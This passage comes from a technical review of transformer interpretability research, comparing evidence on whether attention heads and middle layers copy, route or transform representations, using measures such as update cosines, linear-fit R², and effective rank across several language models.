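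The head also does more than look up a separate answer for each token. Gould and colleagues found that tokens from different sequences share directions in the head's input that represent the last digit of a number. When they took the vector for "fifth", removed the direction for 5 and added the one for 7, the head promoted "eighth". These edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months, but only when the new digit was larger than the old one. They didn't work for days or letters.

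On ordinary text, the successor head also copies, so a single label would not fully describe it. By one measure, 33% of its contribution to predicting the next token came from succession, 11% from copying and another 11% from acronyms.

Elhelo and Geva asked GPT-4o to describe the strongest patterns in M and found other heads that change what they carry. In Pythia 6.9B, head 16.11 maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month", and head 22.13 maps anatomical terms to related medical ones, such as "retinal" to "eye".

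Here is where these heads are, with layers numbered from one:

| Type of head | What it writes | Model | Layer | Normalised depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | A copy | GPT-2 small | 3 and 5 of 12 | 0.25 and 0.42 |
| Induction | A copy | GPT-2 small | 6 and 7 of 12 | 0.50 and 0.58 |
| Name mover | A copy | GPT-2 small | 10 and 11 of 12 | 0.83 and 0.92 |
| Negative name mover | The negative of a copy | GPT-2 small | 11 and 12 of 12 | 0.92 and 1.00 |
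| Successor | Something different | Pythia-1.4B | 13 of 24 | 0.54 |
| Longer time period | Something different | Pythia 6.9B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 |
| Related medical term | Something different | Pythia 6.9B | 23 of 32 | 0.72 |

The content-changing heads fit the claim about middle layers fairly well, as do the late name movers, which route information without changing it. The induction heads do not fit, since they copy at almost the same normalised depth at which the successor head increments. Being in the middle layers is therefore not enough to show that a head transforms what it carries. These examples are weak evidence of how common each type is, because researchers chose the tasks first and then looked for heads that perform them.

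### Counting heads across whole models

Elhelo and Geva's survey is a better guide, since it covers every head in six models. These are the numbers of heads that met their threshold for some of the relations:

| Model | Copy a common word | Copy a name | Country to capital | Object to class | Year to next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 35 | 71 | 60 | 17 | 47 |
| Phi-2 | 15 | 25 | 17 | 12 | 16 |
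| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 27 | 26 | 11 | 14 |
| Pythia 12B | 9 | 23 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 14 | 26 | 13 | not tested |

The table cannot show whether copying or changing content is more common. The copying columns use a stricter test, because the copied token has to rank first (or in the top three for Llama). One head can also appear in several columns, and each of the three name movers in GPT-2 small also implements many other relations.

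Some of this overlap may come from the test itself. Related words such as "France" and "Paris" often have similar vectors, so a head that imperfectly copies "France" could also put "Paris" in its top ten. Elhelo and Geva considered whether similarity between embeddings could explain their results, and ran the test on random matrices. Almost none passed, but random matrices scramble the similarities that a copying head keeps. An OV matrix close to the identity would be a stricter control. If it passed the country-to-capital test, some of the heads in that column might only be copying.

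General copying is weak. In the five models for which the paper lists top scores, no head copied more than 53% of the common words tested. But name copying reached 96% in Pythia 6.9B, so the strongest copying heads appear to specialise in certain tokens.

A head's relation score also predicts its output less well when earlier words can influence the head. For copying in Pythia 6.9B, the correlation between score and output was 0.88 when the head could attend only to the word in question and 0.45 when it could attend to the rest of the prompt. The difference is partly due to where the head attends. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes heads whose OV matrix could turn "apple" into "fruit" but which have trouble attending to the right word. The paper proposes letting heads use one another's attention weights.

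Elhelo and Geva report that heads with at least one of the 20 relations lie mostly in the middle and upper layers. GPT-4o's descriptions of heads show a similar trend. In GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, it recognised a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads per layer in the middle and upper layers, and in 20% to 60% in the early and last layers.

The survey included copying among its relations, and GPT-4o could have named it as a pattern, so many heads in the outer layers show neither recognisable copying nor recognisable change. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads compute general features for later layers to use, which token scores cannot express. If so, the survey leaves the role of the early layers largely open.

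### Moving task information in the middle layers

Some heads carry information about the task rather than a word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged the outputs of a few heads over many such prompts. Adding the resulting vector to a prompt without examples could make the model perform the task. In GPT-J, most of these heads were in the middle layers. They are at least partly routing information, because they move a representation of the task to the position where the model uses it.

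*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) reports a similar case in the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B. In one set of prompts, the model had to choose an answer based on the language of a passage. Mazaheri replaced one component's output at the position of the question with its output from a run on a passage in another language, then measured how readable the other language had become a few layers later.

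The effect peaked at a normalised depth of about 0.6, where it was at least 17 times as large as at any earlier depth outside the surrounding window. Replacing only the attention output at that depth produced 85% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream. None of the MLP outputs he tested within the window had a positive effect. The peak was much weaker when the task did not require the language.

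This is evidence that attention moves information in the middle of a model, where the claim would have us expect transformation. It does not show that attention only routed the information, because Mazaheri did not find the path from the passage to the question, and the language might have changed form on the way. The location of the peak also depended on the measure. It was clearly in the window on two of his measures, but not on a percentile rank, because the rank was already close to its maximum.

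### Copies that the unembedding cannot read

Token scores do not detect a copy that a head writes in directions the unembedding does not use. Suppose a residual stream has six dimensions, and the embeddings of A, B and C and the unembedding use only the first three. If a head copies the values in those three dimensions exactly into dimensions four to six at another position, every entry of M is zero and the copying score is undefined.

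A later head could move the numbers back to the first three dimensions. Its own M would also be zero, because token embeddings contain nothing in the dimensions it reads. Only the path through both heads reveals the copy:

E × W_OV(earlier head) × W_OV(later head) × U = identity matrix

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes such products for two heads in different layers. The earlier head's output can also affect where the later head attends. The relevant product then combines the earlier head's OV matrix with the later head's QK matrix, which is the product of its query and key matrices and is used to score the positions it could attend to. This happens in induction, so the copy that a previous-token head makes doesn't have to be in a form that the unembedding can decode.

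*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyses a theoretical model in which attention heads repeatedly copy vectors and their OV matrices rotate the copies into separate subspaces. After two heads, the residual stream at one position is a sum of eight vectors, four for tokens and four for positions, and a third head can still read any of them.

Trained models also need a different test, because comparing a head's input and output vectors could make a change of space look like a change of content. Gould and colleagues passed each token through the model's first MLP before applying a head's OV matrix, because successor heads read the output of that MLP instead of the raw embedding. They concluded that the successor head reads from one space and writes to another. To check that these spaces differ mainly in form, they trained a linear map from the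 first to the second. After mapping, the unembedding could identify the original token for 97.4% of 1,000 tokens not used in training, so a head that applied such a map would only be copying.

Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, report a possible example in the first layer of a small three-layer model. The model predicts sequences of 40-dimensional vectors in which every vector is a fixed multiple of the last plus a constant vector. Almost all of the first layer's heads attend to the previous vector. Their OV matrices do not look like copying matrices, but when Bhargav and Gu plotted the output against the input, dimension by dimension, the points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.83). Because 84% of the output's norm lay outside the embedding subspace, they concluded that the heads copy within that subspace while also writing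 outside it.

The 84% figure is weak evidence for this explanation, because the embedding covers 40 of the stream's 128 dimensions and a random vector would have about 83% of its norm outside them. If the inputs lay entirely inside the embedding's subspace, an output with 84% of its norm outside it could not give an R² above roughly 0.29. The inputs must therefore have a large component outside the subspace too, perhaps information about position, and the heads may be copying that as well. The straight line is better evidence that a first-layer head can copy without appearing to, though it comes from a model that never processed language.

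Another problem is that a copying operation may be spread across several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model into matrices that each read one direction and write one direction, trained so that the model needs as few of them as possible for any given input. In attention layers, most of these matrices span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also found that heads involved in previous-token behaviour use OV subspaces that do not overlap. Each head may therefore carry a different part of the previous token's vector, in which case the copy would be visible only in the sum of the heads' outputs.

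## The size and direction of each layer's update

A head's weights determine what it would write if it attended to a particular token, but to measure how much a whole layer changes the residual stream on a real text, researchers have to run the model and record each layer's update. They then compare the update's length and direction with the stream's, or test how well a linear function of the stream can predict the update.

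These measures are suited to claims about depth because the same procedure works for every layer. But they give different results for where most of the change happens. Two of them show it concentrated in the middle layers of some models, while the others show it concentrated in the first half of the network, at the ends or nowhere in particular.

### Three numbers for one update

Let h be the stream entering a layer at one position, and let u be the layer's update, a + m. Three simple measures compare them:

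relative norm = length of u ÷ length of h

update cosine = (u · h) ÷ (length of u × length of h)

input-output cosine = cosine between h and h + u

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For single sublayers, researchers compare the attention update a with h, and the MLP update m with h + a.

Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and the update is (0, 1), so the output is (10, 1). The input-output cosine is 10 ÷ √101, or about 0.995, so the layer looks as if it did almost nothing. The update cosine is 0, so everything the layer wrote looks new. Both numbers are correct because the layer added a small vector orthogonal to the stream.

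The relative norm r and the update cosine c together determine the input-output cosine:

input-output cosine = (1 + rc) ÷ √(1 + 2rc + r²)

Here are the three measures for several possible updates to a stream of (10, 0):

| Update | Relative norm | Update cosine | Input-output cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.995 |
| (0, 10) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.707 |
| (5, 0) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| (−5, 0) | 0.50 | −1 | 1 |
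| (−1, 5) | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.874 |

The cosine similarity between a layer's input and output stays near 1 when the update is small, whatever its direction, or when a large update only stretches or shrinks the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts found very high input-output cosines, often close to 1, between all neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025).

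In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) found something similar in GPT-2 using a different measure, centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same tokens. The attention outputs differed a lot from one layer to the next, while the MLP inputs, which also contain the accumulated residual stream, hardly changed.

### How to read the update cosine

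In the usual interpretation of the update cosine, given by Csordás and colleagues, a negative value means that the layer erases features, a value near zero means that it writes new ones, and a positive value means that it strengthens existing ones.

They warn that models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so the reading may not apply neatly to real streams. They also warn that if a layer erases or strengthens one feature while writing another, the new feature does not show up in the cosine. In the last row of the table, for example, the update (−1, 5) removes a tenth of the old feature and writes a new one five times as large as the amount removed, but its negative cosine would class the layer as erasing.

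Opposite changes to existing features can also cancel in the cosine. If the stream is (5, 5) and the update is (−1, 1), the layer weakens one feature and strengthens another by the same amount. The cosine is 0, which suggests a new feature, although the layer has only adjusted two existing ones.

Large components of the stream can hide changes to small ones. If the stream is (100, 1) and the update is (0, −1), the layer erases the second component, yet the cosine between the stream and the update is only −0.01. Real streams can also be lopsided. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that after an early layer of GPT-2, two of the stream's 768 dimensions held 90% of its variance.

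The small components also matter. When Salfati kept only the eight most variable dimensions in consecutive GPT-2 layers, about 95% of the variance remained, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the large components, which may not be the ones that matter for prediction.

Cosines near zero are especially hard to interpret, because unrelated vectors have them too. In a stream with d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 dimensions, so nearly all random updates would have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. One would expect a near-zero cosine from a useful new feature, from noise, or from information that a head has copied from another token. In the worked example, the head could have copied (0, 1) unchanged from an earlier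 position, and the cosine would still be 0 because it compares the update only with the stream at the position where the update arrives.

Random directions are also too simple a baseline if the streams of different tokens share a large component. An update that is the same for every token could then have a clearly positive or negative cosine with the stream at every position while carrying no information about the text. Comparing each update with another token's stream at the same depth would show how much of the cosine is specific to the token.

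### Size and direction in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3

Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems. The average relative norm of the updates was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was sharper for attention than for the MLPs.

Some decline would occur in any model of this kind, because the stream grows with depth. If the embedding and all the updates have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the relative norm of layer k is 1/√k, which gives 0.22 at layer 20, 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80. This curve falls fastest at the start and has no step in the middle, so steady growth of the stream does not explain the step that Csordás and colleagues found there. Training can offset the growth by giving later layers larger weights, though they note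 that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages this.

The update cosine changes at about the same depth. It is near zero in the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. It is then negative for most of the rest of the first half, and turns abruptly positive near the middle. The usual interpretation is that the model gathers context, strengthens some features, erases others for many layers and then reinforces those that remain.

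The change of sign and the drop in relative size are not fully independent evidence of a new phase, because the direction of the updates affects how fast the stream grows. An update with a relative norm of 0.2 lengthens the stream by about 8% if its cosine with the stream is 0.3, and shortens it by about 4% if the cosine is −0.3. Once the cosine turns positive, the stream grows faster, so later updates of the same length are smaller relative to it.

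Csordás and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3. The cosines followed a similar course in all of them, but the norms differed. The two other Llama models had the same drop in relative norm near the middle. The later layers of the Qwen models maintained their contributions better, especially in the 14B. Qwen 3 32B was the clearest exception, since its early layers contributed less than its late ones. The sudden drop may therefore be more a feature of Llama than of language models in general.

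The plots for these other models cut off relative norms above 1.5, which suggests that at least some sublayers or layers add a vector longer than the one already in the stream. A long update is not necessarily a transformation, because a head can also produce one by copying a long vector. Short updates can still matter. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half changed the prediction of the current token, although it had little effect on later tokens.

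### Where the sign changes in Qwen2.5

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) averaged the update cosines of the attention block, the MLP and the whole layer. They call the depth at which this average goes from negative to positive the effective depth, because they think the layers beyond it make only minor refinements.

The study covers Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. Each size comes in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Hu and colleagues ran them on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, on GSM8K and on AIME24, a set of problems from a school mathematics contest. These are the normalised depths at which the sign changed, with the range over the three versions:

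| Model size | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.61–0.75 | 0.61–0.71 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.43–0.75 | 0.61–0.68 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.69–0.73 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays roughly constant across model sizes, kinds of training and levels of difficulty. The table mostly supports this. The average is 0.62 on HellaSwag and 0.66 on each of the two sets of maths problems, a difference of about one layer in a 28-layer model. The sign change came no later in models trained to reason at length than in the others.

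The table fits the claim about middle layers better than does the paper's own description, which says that erasure dominates the first half of the model and that the transition comes near the middle. Of the 36 values, 35 are above 0.55, so the negative stretch usually continues well past the halfway point. If it begins after a few early layers, as the paper's curves suggest, it covers most of the middle layers.

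The exact layer where the sign changes is less reliable than the general pattern. In the 7B base model, the sign changed at the same layer on HellaSwag and AIME24 but five layers earlier on GSM8K. When a curve stays close to zero for several layers, a small shift can move the crossing point by several layers.

The meaning of "effective depth" also depends on how it is measured. Hu and colleagues applied the final unembedding to the stream at each layer to see when the model's eventual prediction begins to appear. On two such measures, the transition came at a normalised depth of 0.75 to 0.97 in every case but one, where it came at 0.07. They acknowledge that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable, particularly those based on early predictions. Even so, the prediction takes shape at a different depth from the one where updates stop opposing the stream.

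### The same curve under different names

Zhang and colleagues use update cosines as further evidence that middle layers transform representations. In Qwen3-8B, the cosines tended to be positive in the outer layers and closer to zero or negative in the middle layers. Qwen3-4B was similar, with weaker and sometimes negative cosines in the middle. In Qwen3-14B, the cosines were strongly positive early on, weaker in the middle and moderately positive later.

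The two models from other families varied more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines were clearly negative in a middle region and then became increasingly positive. In Gemma 3 12B, they rose and fell throughout the model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to alternating preservation and transformation in neighbouring layers.

They count all five profiles as consistent with their claim. This is reasonable for the Qwen models and Llama, since the middle of each profile differs from both ends. But if weak, negative and fluctuating cosines can all be signs of transformation, it is hard to see what curve for Gemma would have counted against the claim.

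Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B can be compared directly with those of Csordás and colleagues, because both studies tested this model and used GSM8K. Csordás and colleagues place the negative cosines in the first half of the model, and Zhang and colleagues place them in the middle. A negative region that starts after the early layers and ends near the midpoint fits either description, so the two groups disagree mostly about what to call the layers and what the values mean.

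Csordás and colleagues interpret the first layer's near-zero cosine as a sign that it mainly brings in context from neighbouring tokens, which is routing. Zhang and colleagues interpret near-zero cosines in the middle layers as a sign of transformation. The cosine alone doesn't justify using different interpretations at different depths. If near-zero cosines indicated transformation everywhere, the first layer of Llama 3.1 70B would count as a transforming layer, contrary to the claim that outer layers preserve and route information. Some of the change in the middle layers could also be routing, if the interpretation used for the first layer applied there.

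Zhang and colleagues also describe the positive cosines of late layers as a return to "prediction-oriented routing". But a positive cosine shows only that the update points partly in the same direction as the existing stream at that position, and so lengthens it. It does not show that information has moved between positions, or that the extra length helps the prediction.

### Predicting one layer from the one before

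Another way to look for transformation is to ask whether a linear map could do the layer's job. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, collected the streams entering and leaving each layer in models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. With one token's vector in each row, they subtracted the average vector and rescaled the two tables of numbers, X and Y, so that the squares in each sum to one. The linearity score is what remains after subtracting the smallest possible squared error:

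linearity score = 1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

The minimum is over all matrices A, so the score is the share of the variation in Y that the best linear map explains. It was close to 1 in every model, typically about 0.99.

Scores this high are weak evidence that the layer's own computation is linear. Suppose the update is a tenth as long as the stream and no linear map can predict any part of it. The best linear map then just copies the stream, and the score is still 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1²) = 0.990.

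Razzhigaev and colleagues report that the updates are short, which partly explains their result, and that linearity falls considerably when they subtract the incoming stream and score only the update. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), a toolkit for models that process both text and images, uses the same kind of score and also has a version without the residual part.

In another experiment, they trained small models with an extra penalty that pushed the streams of successive layers towards the same direction. Performance improved on several benchmarks, and the layers became less linear when measured without the residual part. A layer can evidently change the stream's direction less while the vector it adds becomes harder to predict linearly from the layer's input.

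Salfati fitted a linear map to the updates of whole layers. In Mistral 7B, the share of variance it explained (R²) rose from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.45 in the sixth, 0.58 in the sixteenth, 0.64 in the twenty-sixth and 0.93 in the last. He interprets this to mean that early layers construct features non-linearly and late layers refine them almost linearly. If so, most of the transformation happens at the start rather than in the middle. In GPT-2, however, R² was about 0.95 at every depth.

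Some of the low early values have a simpler explanation. The map's only input is the stream at the position where the update arrives, so it cannot predict what attention brings in from other positions. In the toy layer, no function of position 2's own vector, (0, 0), could have predicted the exact copy it received from position 1. A poor fit for a whole layer can therefore come from routing as well as transformation.

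The fitting method may also contribute to the rise. Salfati describes computing R² on the same 8,192 tokens used to fit the map. Mistral's stream has 4,096 dimensions, and an unrestricted linear map with that many inputs would explain about half the variance of pure noise. Salfati limited this overfitting by penalising large coefficients. But if the penalty was equally strong at every layer, it would have constrained the fit less as the stream grew in magnitude, and R² would tend to rise with depth for that reason alone. Computing R² on new tokens would show whether the fitting method contributed.

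The fit also depends on the layers below. Replacing only the last layer of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71. When Salfati replaced five layers in sequence, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151, because each replacement changed the next layer's inputs. A good linear fit therefore describes a layer's behaviour only on the inputs it normally receives.

### Fitting the MLP alone

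Predicting only the MLP's output avoids the problem with routing, since an MLP works on each position separately. It also fits the definition of transformation for a linear reader, because only the part of the output that a linear map cannot predict could be new to that reader.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, made this measurement on three small models, each with 12 layers. He solved for the best linear map exactly and scored it on tokens that he had not used for fitting:

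| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In GPT-2 and llama-160m, the MLPs are least linear in the interior layers, as the claim about depth predicts. In Pythia-160m, the least linear MLP is in the second layer, and the linear fit mostly improves from the fifth layer on. Whipp finds no rule about depth that holds for all three models. Because GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, number of layers and activation function, he concludes that training, not architecture, determines which MLPs are nearly linear.

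These values depend on solving for the linear map exactly. In the second layer of GPT-2, the exact map reached an R² of 0.95, but a linear map that Whipp trained for 3,000 steps reached only about 0.25. The activations vary so unevenly between directions that ordinary training needs around 50,000 steps, and stopping too soon could make a linear relationship look non-linear. R² also gives the most weight to the output features that vary most, and in GPT-2 one of these has about 100 times the median variance.

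Non-linear computation does not always matter much for the prediction. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP at a time with its best linear approximation and measured how much perplexity rose. Across six GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the replacements that raised perplexity least were usually in the middle layers. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the eleventh of 32 MLPs raised it by 1.9%, while replacing the first raised it by 513%.

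In every model Balogh tested, the MLP that was most harmful to replace with a linear approximation was in the first 30% or the last 15% of the layers, although he tested only five or six layers in three of the Pythia models. This is almost the reverse of Whipp's result for GPT-2, where the middle MLPs are the hardest to approximate. The models differ in size, but both results could hold even for the same model, because a layer can make a very non-linear contribution that hardly affects the next-token prediction. In Whipp's own tests, too, a better fit didn't always mean a smaller rise in perplexity. Replacing the eleventh MLP raised perplexity by 12 points in Pythia-160m, where R² was 0.86, and by 5.5 points in GPT-2, where it was 0.67.

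### Which measures favour the middle layers

| Measure | Where the change is greatest | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Relative norm | First half and last few layers of Llama 3.1 | Late layers in Qwen 3 32B |
| Input-output cosine | Very little change at any depth in Llama 3.1 70B | |
| Negative update cosine | From the early layers to a depth of about 0.5 to 0.75 in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 | Fluctuates throughout Gemma 3 12B |
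| Whole update that a linear map cannot predict | First layers of Mistral 7B | Little variation in GPT-2 |
| MLP output that a linear map cannot predict | Interior of GPT-2 and llama-160m | Second layer of Pythia-160m |
| Cost of making one MLP linear | Towards one end or the other in GPT-2 and Pythia | |

The update cosine provides the broadest support for the claim, since it dips between the early and late layers in several sizes of Llama and Qwen. It most clearly shows that these layers' updates oppose the existing residual stream. This is good evidence that the layers do more than preserve information, but a layer can cancel old information without computing anything new. The MLP fits are a better test of transformation, and they indicate more of it in the middle layers in only two of three small models.

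## How the result changes with the sublayers included

A layer's update combines an attention update, which can bring in information from other positions, with an MLP update, which cannot. Whether the middle layers stand out may therefore depend on whether researchers measure the attention update, the MLP update or both together.

Zhang and colleagues scored attention alone, the MLP alone, and the two updates together in the same model families. In Qwen3-8B, the composition-oriented heads clustered in the middle layers, but the MLP scores changed gradually with depth. When they scored the two updates together, a sharper region of high composition appeared in the later middle layers.

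### Scoring layers instead of heads

To compute layer-level scores, Zhang and colleagues recorded two series for each layer, the norm of its MLP update m and the norm of its whole update a + m, at each generated token. They then compared pairs of layers in the same way as pairs of heads. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, which form 630 pairs, and each layer's score is the average over its pairings with the other 35 layers.

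A high preservation score for an early MLP means that its norm shares information with the norms of other MLPs, perhaps because they all write longer updates for rare words than for common ones. The MLP may still change the stream, because these scores, like those for heads, do not compare a layer's output with its input.

In the MLP scores for Qwen3-8B, preservation is more prominent in the earlier layers, and composition grows stronger towards the later intermediate layers. Zhang and colleagues accept that the exact profile depends on which sublayers are included, but argue that both versions of the profile still place the strongest transformation in a restricted range of depth, away from the outermost layers.

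The combined profile fits that description better than the MLP profile does. The MLP scores shift gradually, without a clear boundary, so it is hard to identify a restricted range. Zhang and colleagues also do not describe the MLP scores returning to preservation near the output, although their claim about outer layers covers both ends of the model.

Averaging over partners probably biases the method against the combined result, which makes that result a little more credible. A middle layer of Qwen3-8B is on average about 9 layers from its partners, while the first and last layers are on average 18 away. If neighbouring layers have more similar norms than distant ones, the averaging should bias the middle layers towards preservation, but the combined result shows composition there.

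### Less regular profiles in Llama and Gemma

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in four other models:

| Model | MLP update alone | Attention and MLP updates together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Smooth shift from preservation to composition | Composition more concentrated at intermediate depth |
| Qwen3-14B | Composition spread over a wide interior range | Clearer contrast between the interior and both ends |
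| Llama 3.1 8B | Uneven, with strong variation between nearby layers | More composition in intermediate layers than at the ends, but still uneven |
| Gemma 3 12B | Composition and preservation fluctuate across depth | An interior region, less smooth than in the Qwen models |

Including attention makes the interior region easier to see in every model, though by different amounts. In the Qwen models, the MLP scores alone already show some order. In Llama and Gemma, the evidence for an interior region comes mostly from the combined scores, and even those vary a lot from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transformation in Llama may depend more on how attention and the MLP work together, and that Gemma may transform representations in several local stages.

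Gemma's irregular profile may have a simpler explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe recording the outputs of the attention and MLP modules, but Gemma 3 normalises each output before adding it to the stream. Normalisation removes most changes in length. If they recorded the outputs before this step, the Gemma series partly reflect fluctuations that never reached the stream, and the combined series measures a different vector from the layer's actual update. Recording the stream before and after each layer and taking the difference would avoid the problem.

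### The missing attention series

Zhang and colleagues scored individual heads but did not score the norm of the attention update a by itself. An average over heads cannot replace the norm of their sum, because a layer's heads can write in opposite directions and partly cancel.

This gap matters to their explanation of the sharper region. For Qwen3-4B, they reason that a middle region visible only in the MLP scores would suggest a purely feed-forward effect, while one visible only among the attention heads could reflect routing. Since the region sharpens when they combine the attention and MLP updates, they infer that the two work together to transform information, with attention selecting what the MLPs then change.

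Coordination between the sublayers is plausible given what they can do, but the sharpening could occur without it. The attention updates might have a sharp middle region of their own, which would show up in the combined scores. The Qwen3-8B results are weak evidence for this. Composition is strongest in the middle layers for the heads and grows towards later layers for the MLPs, and the combined region lies roughly between the two, as it might if the combined scores were a simple mixture.

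Attention could also raise the composition score by changing more slowly from token to token. Suppose that a and m always point in the same direction, so that their norms add, and that the two norms are independent with equal variance. If the autocorrelation is 0.5 for the MLP norm and 0.9 for the attention norm, it is 0.7 for their sum. For two unrelated layers of this kind, the composition score rises from 0.288 with the MLP norms alone to 0.673 with the combined norms, even though the layers still carry no information jointly.

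### Why the combined score is not a sum

Even with an attention series, one could not add its scores to the MLP scores and get the combined ones. The norm of a sum also depends on the angle between the two vectors:

‖a + m‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖m‖² + 2a·m

The last term has the same sign as the cosine between the two updates. Here are two steps of generation in which only this term changes:

| Step | a | m | a + m | Norm of a | Norm of m | Norm of a + m |
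|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (−2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (5, 1) | 3 | 2.24 | 5.10 |

The dot product a·m goes from −6 to 6, so the squared norm of the sum goes from 9 + 5 − 12 = 2 to 9 + 5 + 12 = 26. If a response alternated between these steps, the MLP-only and attention-only series would both be flat, with nothing to decompose, while the combined series would alternate between √2 ≈ 1.41 and √26 ≈ 5.10.

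Conversely, both separate norms can change while the combined norm stays at 5, as when a goes from (3, 0) to (4, 0) and m goes from (0, 4) to (0, 3).

A combined profile can differ from the MLP profile because of attention's norm, the angle between the two updates, or both. To separate these, one could score a third series, √(‖a‖² + ‖m‖²), where a and m are the attention and MLP updates. This series includes both norms but leaves out the angle. If the sharp region remained, the angle would not be needed to explain it. If the region disappeared, that would be better evidence that the angle matters. It still would not prove that the sublayers coordinate, since both could be responding separately to the same feature of the residual stream.

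The longer update also has more influence on the combined series. If a and m are at right angles and have norms of 1 and 10, doubling the norm of a raises the combined norm by only 1.5%. Zhang and colleagues standardise each series after adding the vectors, which is too late to correct this imbalance. In a model like Llama 3.1 70B, where attention's updates shrink more sharply than the MLPs' near the middle, the combined series would reflect attention more in the first half than in the second. Part of its change with depth could therefore come from the changing balance between attention and MLP updates.

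### Opposite effects on rank

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured the two sublayers separately by recording the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP. He compared the vectors at all positions in a prompt instead of following one position through a response.

His main measure is effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the differences between tokens occupy. He subtracts the average token vector, computes the covariance between every pair of positions and divides each eigenvalue of the resulting matrix by their total. If p stands for these shares:

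effective rank = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.18. Eliasof uses "bottleneck" to mean the depth with the lowest effective rank.

He tested the sublayers at the bottleneck of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 240 multiple-choice questions from HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and ARC-Challenge (school science). He also measured how strongly tokens in different answer options vary together, compared with tokens in the same option. These are the average changes, relative to the value just before each sublayer:

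| Measure | Attention (95% interval) | MLP (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | +5.4% (1.3% to 10.6%) | −6.6% (−12.9% to −1.7%) |
| Association between options ÷ association within options | −4.0% (−7.9% to −0.7%) | +2.5% (0.7% to 4.7%) |

The effects of attention and the MLP had opposite signs in all six combinations of model and dataset. The intervals are wide, so the direction of each effect is better established than its size.

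Multiplying the two sublayers' average changes in rank suggests that the whole layer lowers rank by about 1.6%. A researcher who compared only the layer's input and output could miss that each sublayer has a larger effect, which the other mostly reverses.

The second measure gave a more surprising result. Attention can carry information from one answer option to another, but it weakened the association between options relative to the association within each option. This may be because attention also moves information within an option, and did more of that at this depth. The measure cannot test this explanation because it records association between positions, not where information came from.

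Effective rank can also fall without the MLP combining information. Suppose four tokens have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Their effective rank is 3, because subtracting the average removes one direction. If one vector becomes ten times as long, the effective rank falls to 1.15, although no vector has changed direction.

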